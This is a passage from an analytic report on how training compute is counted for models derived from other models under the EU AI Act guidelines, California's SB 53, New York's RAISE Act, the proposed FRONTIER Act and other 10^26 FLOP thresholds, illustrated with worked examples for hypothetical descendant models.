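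Companies' total computing capacity has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed to roughly tripling its compute spending in 2026. This is weaker evidence about training budgets, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users.

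An old model therefore saves a leading developer very little compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated how many runs the size of GPT-4's the largest data center could complete in a month. At 20 a month, repeating one would take the equivalent of a day and a half of its capacity.

A company's next model may not take more compute than its last, even when the industry's largest runs are growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 broke this pattern. Continuing it would have required 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. For a particular series of models, g may be much lower than five, which would make inherited compute more important.

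The average could fall too. Epoch AI expects that the leading companies may soon use so much of the world's AI compute that their growth will depend on how fast total production grows. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. With e = 0.5, the ratio would be 1.25 if budgets grew 2.5-fold per generation. It would be about 1.5 if spending stayed flat and only chip performance per dollar improved, at the recent rate of 1.49 times a year.

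For companies that build on other developers' models, the progress of open-weight models matters more than any of these growth rates. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 are available, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

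The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside companies running the open models poorly during private tests.

Even if open models lagged by eight months, developers building on them would inherit a great deal of compute. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases by a factor of 1.7 in four months and 2.9 in eight. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If capability depended only on compute, an open model eight months behind that level would have an adjusted compute of about 1.7 × 10^26.

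Suppose, more cautiously, that the open model's adjusted compute is 10^26 FLOP and that a company trains it further with 10^24 FLOP. If half of the open model's adjusted compute carries over, the new model's adjusted compute is 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 51 times what the company used. If only a tenth carries over, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although the company used only a tenth of that amount. No one has measured e, the fraction that carries over, for models of this size, but in this example the adjusted compute falls below the threshold only if e is below 0.09.

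## Applying the EU AI Act to a model with ancestors

The EU AI Act doesn't use adjusted compute. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Article 51 applies to a model's cumulative training compute. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this total as covering work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Neither text explains how to treat a model built from other models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply most of the missing detail. An auditor who follows them has four questions to answer, in this order:

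1. Did the original model's provider make the new model, or did another company?
2. Which operations count?
3. Which threshold applies?
4. When must the developer notify the Commission?

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the best available guide to how it will treat a particular model.

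### The rules in force at the end of 2026

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. By December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have revised the guidelines or changed the 10^25 threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 2025.

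The figures could still change. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model. The final guidelines raised it to 10^23 because the smaller models behind the earlier figure came from academic and non-profit research groups. The Act also allows the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

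Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Neither set was mainly about compute, but providers start with a compute figure when they check whether a model meets the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have made both checks.

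For now, that figure comes from the provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter from civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute claims.

### Same provider or another company

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, even after release. If Base's provider makes Further-trained, it has therefore updated Base, not created a new model. The provider must keep one set of documentation up to date and add the compute for the further training to Base's total.

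Under this rule, products that look separate can count as one model. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, all of these would be the same model under the guidelines.

The rule also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for models they released before 2 August 2025, and that deadline applies throughout a model's lifecycle. If a provider released Base in June 2025 and Further-trained a year later, the 2027 deadline would seemingly cover both. Another company that released an identical model in 2026 would have to comply from the start.

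The guidelines have no rule for a lineage that branches. If Base's provider makes both Further-trained and Enlarged, giving each branch its own total fits the guidelines' annex better than combining them. Under the annex, providers should count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the training of Enlarged contributed nothing to Further-trained. Read literally, though, the guidelines treat all three models as one, whose training runs add up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

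A company that changes a model without acting on behalf of the model's provider is a downstream modifier. Sometimes it's unclear who made the change, for instance when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

A company can also become the provider of someone else's model without training it. If Base's provider has clearly ruled out its use in the EU, and another company builds Base into a product it sells there, the Commission considers the second company to be Base's provider.

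### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, which counts compute by default and lists specific exclusions. The annex deals with most of the operations in a lineage:

| Compute used for | Counts towards cumulative training compute? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes |
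| Earlier training of weights the model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |
| Evaluating the model or probing it for weaknesses | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
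| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | No |

Inherited compute therefore counts in full, regardless of who used it. The annex lists merging, averaging and initialising a model with existing weights as examples, so the rule also covers further training and model expansion. The annex doesn't mention parent models that share an ancestor, but counting each training run once is enough to include all the compute behind the merged weights.

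If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate all of them to find those 10. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away the results, its compute doesn't count, because the only benefit was what the staff learned. The developer's records have to show which of these happened. In the version of Distilled where Base generated 30 trillion tokens and the developer kept a third, the full 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of generation counts.

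The compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. The 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate 10 trillion tokens with Base for Distilled would count only if the text stayed private. The guidelines don't address text that a developer publishes only after training on it.

The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. A teacher's forward passes and a reward model's scoring help improve the new model, so the compute for both counts toward the total under the general rule, although the annex doesn't discuss scoring specifically.

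Recomputation can mislead an auditor who works from chip records. To save memory, some training software discards intermediate values from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. This can add another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8 FLOP instead of the 6 in the parameter formula. If both stages of Enlarged's training ran this way, counting everything the chips did would give 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8.82 × 10^24, and would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

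Operations count equally in every number format, so an auditor shouldn't discount those that used shorter numbers.

### The narrower count for other models

For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Developers use this definition to check whether a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and modifiers use it to compare their own training with that of an original model without systemic risk. Developers always need the cumulative total to check whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

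The two definitions can differ considerably for reinforcement learning. Suppose another company uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Base, with a scoring model of the same size. Updating the weights takes 60% of this, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating and scoring attempts takes the rest. The total exceeds one third of Base's training compute, which is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the updates alone don't. The guidelines don't specify whether generating an attempt contributes "directly" to the update that follows.

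The narrower count for Distilled is the compute used to train the student, 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still more than eight times the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Every model in the lineage generates text and exceeds this threshold, so each is presumably a general-purpose model unless it can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

### The one-third criterion for modifiers

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. The test doesn't apply to the original provider's own updates, because they fall under the lifecycle rule.

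In its published Q&A, the European Commission describes the one-third threshold as high and says most fine-tuning won't reach it. In 2025 it expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first. That can change quickly. If the split Cursor published for Composer 2 refers to FLOP, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or nine times the threshold.

Thomson Reuters' model is a closer case. Its final run took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than a third of the original Qwen model's training compute only if Qwen took less than 1.38 × 10^24 FLOP to train. With 17 billion active parameters, Qwen would reach that figure after training on about 13.5 trillion tokens.

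Sometimes a modifier neither knows the original model's compute nor has enough information to estimate it. The guidelines then replace the original's compute with the relevant threshold:

| Original model | A modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | one third of the original's training compute |
| Compute unknown, with systemic risk | one third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
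| Compute unknown, without systemic risk | one third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

These fallback values usually make the test stricter. The actual threshold for Base is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which a modifier would reach after training on 5 trillion tokens. If nobody outside the company could estimate Base's compute, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 79 billion tokens, and a modest run of further training could make the modifier a provider.

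A modifier may well not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The European Commission lists computational resources among the details a provider must document for the authorities, but not among those it must give to companies that build on its model. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from both kinds of documentation. But if the original model's size and token count are public, the modifier can estimate the compute with the parameter formula and has no reason to use the fallback.

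The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the two fallback values as if they were the general rule. For a model with systemic risk that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, this would put the threshold at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.7 × 10^25. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* correctly says the fallback values apply only when the original model's training compute is unknown.

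The guidelines also don't say which model's compute to use for the one-third test when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company trains Base further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of Base's compute, and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24 to the result. The second run is more than a third of Base's compute but less than a third of the 8.3 × 10^24 behind the model the second company started from. Using the latter figure seems more natural, since that is the model the company modified. But the first company never became a provider under the test, so Base is the only model in the chain with a provider to ask about its training.

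A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties if neither the original nor the modified model has systemic risk. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If the original model already has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, including notification.

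### A provider's own distilled student

The guidelines are unclear about how to treat a student that a company distils from its own model. The paragraph on the lifecycle lists distillation among the techniques that blur the line between models, and therefore defines "model" broadly. On that reading, if Base's provider makes Distilled, the two are one model, and the total includes the compute for Base's pretraining. But the annex excludes the compute for training a teacher.

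The choice makes a difference of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Version of Distilled | Without Base's training | With Base's training |
|---|---|---|
| Base writes 10 trillion tokens, all used | 2.24 × 10^24 | 8.54 × 10^24 |
| Base writes 30 trillion tokens, a third used | 5.04 × 10^24 | 1.13 × 10^25 |

In the first version, Distilled is below 10^25 either way. In the second, the two readings put it on opposite sides of the threshold.

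The annex is the stronger guide for the count itself because it deals specifically with compute. It excludes the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". That phrase seems meant for cases where a provider or regulator argues that teacher and student are the same model, but it may refer only to a model that learns from its own outputs.

The type of student also matters. Distilled starts with new weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which looks like a large pretraining run and so could start a new lifecycle. A provider that removes some layers from Base and repairs it with a little distillation has a much weaker case that the result is a new model. This student also keeps some of Base's weights, so the compute behind them counts under the rule on inherited weights, regardless of the teacher exclusion.

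Even if a student's compute count leaves out its teacher's training, the duties that apply depend on whether the student is a new model or part of the teacher's lifecycle. Suppose a provider trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a student whose own count is 2 × 10^24. If the student belongs to the teacher's lifecycle, it is part of a model with systemic risk, and the provider's duties to assess and reduce that risk extend to it. If it is a new model, it is below the threshold and those duties don't apply unless the Commission designates it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that smaller variants keep general-purpose status if the larger model they came from had it, but doesn't extend that conclusion to systemic risk.

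The lifecycle rule doesn't apply to a student trained by another company, because that company isn't Base's provider. Two identical students of the same teacher could therefore have different legal status depending on who trained them. Until the Commission or the Court clarifies the point, an auditor examining a provider's own student should record both totals and the legal interpretation behind each.

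### Estimates close to the threshold

The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, because providers often have to estimate compute before training is complete. It expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin is wide enough to cover the threshold for two of Base's descendants:

| Model | Estimate | Range at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Further-trained | 1.05 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.37 × 10^25 |
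| Enlarged | 8.82 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25 |

If an estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below 10^25. Under the guidelines, a provider compares the estimate itself with the threshold, not the top or bottom of its range. The provider of Further-trained must therefore notify the Commission and the provider of Enlarged need not, even though the two models' ranges largely overlap.

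Errors also affect the one-third test. The fresh compute for Enlarged is 40% of Base's declared compute. If Base actually took 20% more compute than its provider declared, the same fresh compute would be exactly a third of Base's actual compute, and another company that made Enlarged would no longer exceed the threshold.

### When to notify the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before pretraining starts. Erben and colleagues likewise proposed that providers should notify the Commission after they commit resources to pretraining.

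If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking actual and planned compute throughout the model's life. This matters most for models that providers keep improving. A base model that was well below 10^25 FLOP at release can exceed that threshold years later through reinforcement learning. The two-week period starts when the provider can foresee that the model will exceed it.

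The developer of Further-trained would exceed the threshold after about 8.8 trillion of its 10 trillion new tokens. But if it planned the full run from the start and knew Base's compute, it already knew that the expected total was above the threshold, so waiting until the 8.8 trillionth token to notify would make the notification late.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. For Further-trained, rounding turns 1.05 × 10^25 into 1.1 × 10^25, which makes the excess look like 10% instead of 5%. A provider that doesn't notify risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

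A provider can argue in its notification that the model shouldn't count as having systemic risk. It can show that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models at the time, for example with test results or forecasts based on scaling laws. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Even if the model's capabilities are among the most advanced, the provider can argue that it presents no systemic risk for other reasons, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason because the underlying risk remains. All duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, the provider must notify the Commission again after any substantial change in the facts.

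The developer of Further-trained could have a good case. The model exceeds the threshold by only 5%, and the largest run that Epoch AI knows of used nearly 50 times as much compute. If the extra training was ordinary pretraining, Further-trained is probably only slightly better than Base. The case would be harder to make if the developer had spent the same compute on reinforcement learning.

### The result for each of Base's descendants

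Base is a general-purpose model below the 10^25 threshold. The table gives the results for its descendants, first if another company made them and then if Base's provider did. These results assume that the text Base generated for Distilled stayed private and that the developer used all of it.

| Model | Made by another company | Made by Base's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Further-trained | Fresh compute is 67% of Base's, so the company becomes a provider. Total 1.05 × 10^25: must notify | Same model as Base. Total 1.05 × 10^25: must notify |
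| Enlarged | Fresh compute is 40% of Base's, so the company becomes a provider. Total 8.82 × 10^24: no notification | Same model as Base. Total 8.82 × 10^24: no notification, but must keep tracking compute |
| Distilled | Probably a new model with its own provider. Total 2.24 × 10^24: no notification | May or may not be the same model as Base. Total 2.24 × 10^24 or 8.54 × 10^24: no notification |

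If another company makes Further-trained, that company has to notify the Commission, and Base's provider doesn't. The guidelines discuss a modifier's systemic-risk duties only for cases where the original model already has systemic risk, and Base doesn't. But the modifier is the provider of a model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, so Article 51 applies directly.

Distilled is probably a new model, but the guidelines don't say whether training a student on another company's outputs counts as modifying the teacher. If it did, the one-third test would apply, and Distilled's developer wouldn't become a provider because the narrower count of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP is only 13% of Base's compute. That would be an odd result for a company that trained every weight in the model and released it under its own name. Distilled contains none of Base's weights, so it makes more sense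 to treat its developer as an ordinary provider.

When a merged model exceeds the EU's threshold, it can be unclear who would have to notify the Commission. Suppose two companies each train Base further with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third company averages the weights of the two resulting models. The merged model's cumulative training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24, or 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But each of the first two companies used less than a third of Base's compute, and the third used almost none, so none of them meets the indicative test for becoming a provider. The Commission could still decide that the merge had significantly changed the model's capabilities, which would make the third company the provider.

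## Applying the US state laws and other 10^26 thresholds

California and New York regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies its main definitions from California's. Both laws count some compute from earlier training, but it is unclear whether a company must count compute that another company used.

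If Cursor's published split for Composer 2.5 refers to FLOP, Composer 2.5 would exceed 10^26 only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 78 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Base.

### What SB 53 counts

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The codified version on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, has the same wording.

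When one company makes every model in a lineage, it adds up all the runs that led to the final weights. The law doesn't mention enlarging a model, but doubling a model's size is surely a material modification. The law does mention reinforcement learning and doesn't limit the count to weight updates, so the compute for generating and scoring attempts should count too. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning on Base, with every figure multiplied by ten, the full total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold, but counting only the updates gives 8.82 × 10^25, which is below it.

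SB 53 has no equivalent of the detailed annex to the EU's guidelines. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it sets no estimation method or margin of error. Because the total must "include" the listed items, a regulator could argue that other compute also counts, such as the compute used to generate training text. The argument for counting a teacher's own training is weaker, because the student's developer didn't modify the teacher.

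Developers don't have to publish the total either. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that gives its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute or the model it came from. Outsiders therefore can't use the report to check whether a model is over the threshold.

### When company B builds on company A's weights

Suppose company A trains a model with 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and company B trains it further with 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If A's run counts as the original training run, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and B's model is a frontier model.

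But the duties fall on frontier developers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the frontier-model definition requires. There are two ways to apply this definition to B.

On a whole-lineage reading, B is a frontier developer because the developer test refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. The phrase "the developer applies" limits only the later modifications, so the original run counts no matter who carried it out.

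On an own-compute reading, B isn't a frontier developer, because it used only 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A isn't one either, since it used 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP and didn't train the final model. The final model is a frontier model, but it has no frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for it.

The wording slightly favours the own-compute reading, because the condition about what the person "has used" would seem unnecessary if everyone who trained a frontier model qualified. But the definition also covers training that has only begun, so the condition may instead be there to identify runs that will pass the threshold later.

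The whole-lineage reading also sets no minimum for a developer's own compute. If A's model had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a startup that fine-tuned it with 10^21 FLOP would become a frontier developer after adding 0.0005% to the total. The EU avoids this with its one-third test for modifiers, but SB 53 has no such test. The legislature's findings suggest that it didn't intend this result. It said there that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that those companies' models may need further legislation in future.

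The own-compute reading also leaves a gap. Two companies could each use 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the same weights, and neither would be a frontier developer even though the model's total was 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. This reading would make the rule on later modifications matter mainly when a company builds on its own models, although the text refers to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying whose.

Published summaries don't settle the question. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the count in both states as cumulative. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises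 organisations to ask whether their own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP, which fits the own-compute reading better. It adds that companies aren't frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

An auditor should record both the lineage total and each company's own compute until an authority clarifies which one counts. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting the whole lineage does badly on the first criterion when B doesn't know A's compute. New York may clarify its version sooner because its Department of Financial Services can issue regulations under the RAISE Act. Cooley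 notes that the agency administering California's law has no similar power.

### The distillation clause New York removed

The RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models directly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model if its own compute cost was above $5 million. Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices.

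The clause did not require adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Heim and Koessler assumed a price of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP. At that price, a student crossed the $5 million line at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fourteenth of the main threshold, and a teacher met the $100 million condition only if its training had used at least 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The bill defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The clause therefore didn't cover a student model larger than its teacher, like several in the experiments by Bao and colleagues. It may not have covered on-policy distillation either, because the student learns from grades on its own attempts. It also didn't cover a student of a student, because the teacher had to meet the main definition itself.

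A model that met the definition created duties only for a large developer, meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A startup whose only frontier model was a $6 million student model had no duties, while a company that had trained both the teacher and the student could have duties for both.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, expected the clause to affect very few companies. He cited an estimate by OpenAI's o3-pro that there were probably no distilled models costing more than $5 million at the time, and that about six companies besides the frontier developers would be making them by 2029. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence. Readers' comments on his post show that an earlier version of the bill had no $5 million minimum, so a student model that cost a few hundred dollars would have counted as a frontier model.

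The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source developers, objected that the developer of a teacher model would have to assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from it. The bill did require large developers to describe how they would test whether others could use their model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of serious harm. But students below the $5 million threshold weren't frontier models, so the requirement was narrower than the AI Alliance claimed.

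Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced the whole text. The amendment dropped the distillation clause and both compute-cost conditions, and adopted California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the compute threshold among the amendment's additions, but the original bill already had it.

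Hochul's stated reasons were general. She wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. City & State (2025) reported that she opened the negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53. Legislators probably dropped the clause because SB 53 had nothing like it. Opponents had criticised the clause, but there is no public evidence that legislators removed it for that reason.

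### What the $500 million revenue test does

Both states now define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Same |
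| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | No | In New York only |

A small company that passes the compute threshold by building on a large model therefore has only light duties, even if its model is as capable as a large developer's. It must publish basic facts about its model but doesn't have to publish a risk assessment. If company A's own model is below the threshold, A doesn't have to publish an assessment either.

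Enforcement against small companies also looks weak in New York. The civil penalties section of the New York State Senate text lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for violations by large frontier developers. A small frontier developer that failed to publish a transparency report would break the law but face no fine under that section.

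The revenue can come from any business, so a bank or publisher with $2 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained an open model past the threshold and the law treated it as a frontier developer. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but had no sales would not be a large frontier developer.

The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, but the compute test refers only to the "person" who trained the model. If one subsidiary trained Base and another trained it further, they might count as separate developers under the own-compute reading. An auditor should therefore record which legal entity did each training run.

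### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

A federal bill could replace these state rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports, citing the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. An auditor should check the definitions in Illinois's law, Senate Bill 315, before applying California's results to it.

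The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of California's counting rule. But its definition of a frontier developer leaves out the condition about what the person "has used, or intends to use". It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. This wording better supports the whole-lineage reading, although someone could still argue that the phrase means the entity's own compute.

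The bill counts compute for any "substantial modification", whereas California counts it for "material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. This creates a new difficulty because such changes may use no training compute, while enlarging a model and training it further doesn't clearly fit the definition. The Commerce Department official in charge would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria.

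The same official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill lists improvements in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider. Both these improvements and model reuse let developers reach a given capability with less new compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold.

The bill's size tests use both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the absence of a revenue minimum for the basic duties, because an earlier draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory without sales. Such a laboratory would still be exempt from the duties of a large developer, since a developer must meet both tests. A company with $2 billion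 in revenue that spent $200 million training someone else's open model further would also be exempt from those duties, although California would class it as large if it counted as a frontier developer.

### Other rules at 10^26

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, introduced the 10^26 threshold but didn't explain how to count the compute behind the earlier models a model was built from. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington research institute, traces the high thresholds in later US bills to this order.

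California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 did have a rule for models built from other models. It would have separately covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Only the modifier's own compute counted, so the modifier wouldn't have needed anyone else's records. Because the threshold was fixed, it equaled 30% of the original model's compute if the original was trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the EU's one third, but only 6% if it was trained with 5 × 10^26.

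A US export rule issued in January 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which unpublished model weights needed an export licence. The government rescinded the rule that May.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act also uses the word "cumulative", and the Commission takes it to include compute used by other companies. Korean authorities could interpret the word the same way, but the word alone doesn't require them to.

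### The results for a lineage ten times larger

Multiplying all of the earlier compute figures by ten puts Base at 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, below the US threshold. Its descendants have these results under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act:

| Model | Total, in FLOP | Made by Base's developer | Made by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further-trained | 1.05 × 10^26 | Frontier model, and its developer has duties | Frontier model, but its developer has duties only on the whole-lineage reading |
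| Enlarged | 8.82 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Distilled | 2.24 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |

The total for Distilled includes the compute Base used to write its training text. Adding Base's training would raise it to 8.54 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the threshold. If Base writes three times as much text, the total is above the threshold with Base's training (1.13 × 10^26 FLOP) and below it without (5.04 × 10^25 FLOP). The lower figure is better because neither law clearly includes a teacher's training.

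Neither state's law mentions merging. If the auditor counts Base's training only once, the merger of Coder and Solver at ten times the earlier scale totals 7.98 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The rules differ much more when the original model is above the threshold. Suppose Base took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, other companies made the three descendants, and the new compute was the same as in the table above. Base would have cost $140 million at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed.

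| Rule | Further-trained | Enlarged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, whole-lineage reading | Developer has duties | Developer has duties | Not a frontier model |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, own-compute reading | No duties for the developer | No duties for the developer | Not a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer probably has duties | Developer probably has duties | Not a frontier model |
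| Original RAISE Act | Probably not a frontier model | Probably not a frontier model | Frontier model if about as capable as Base |
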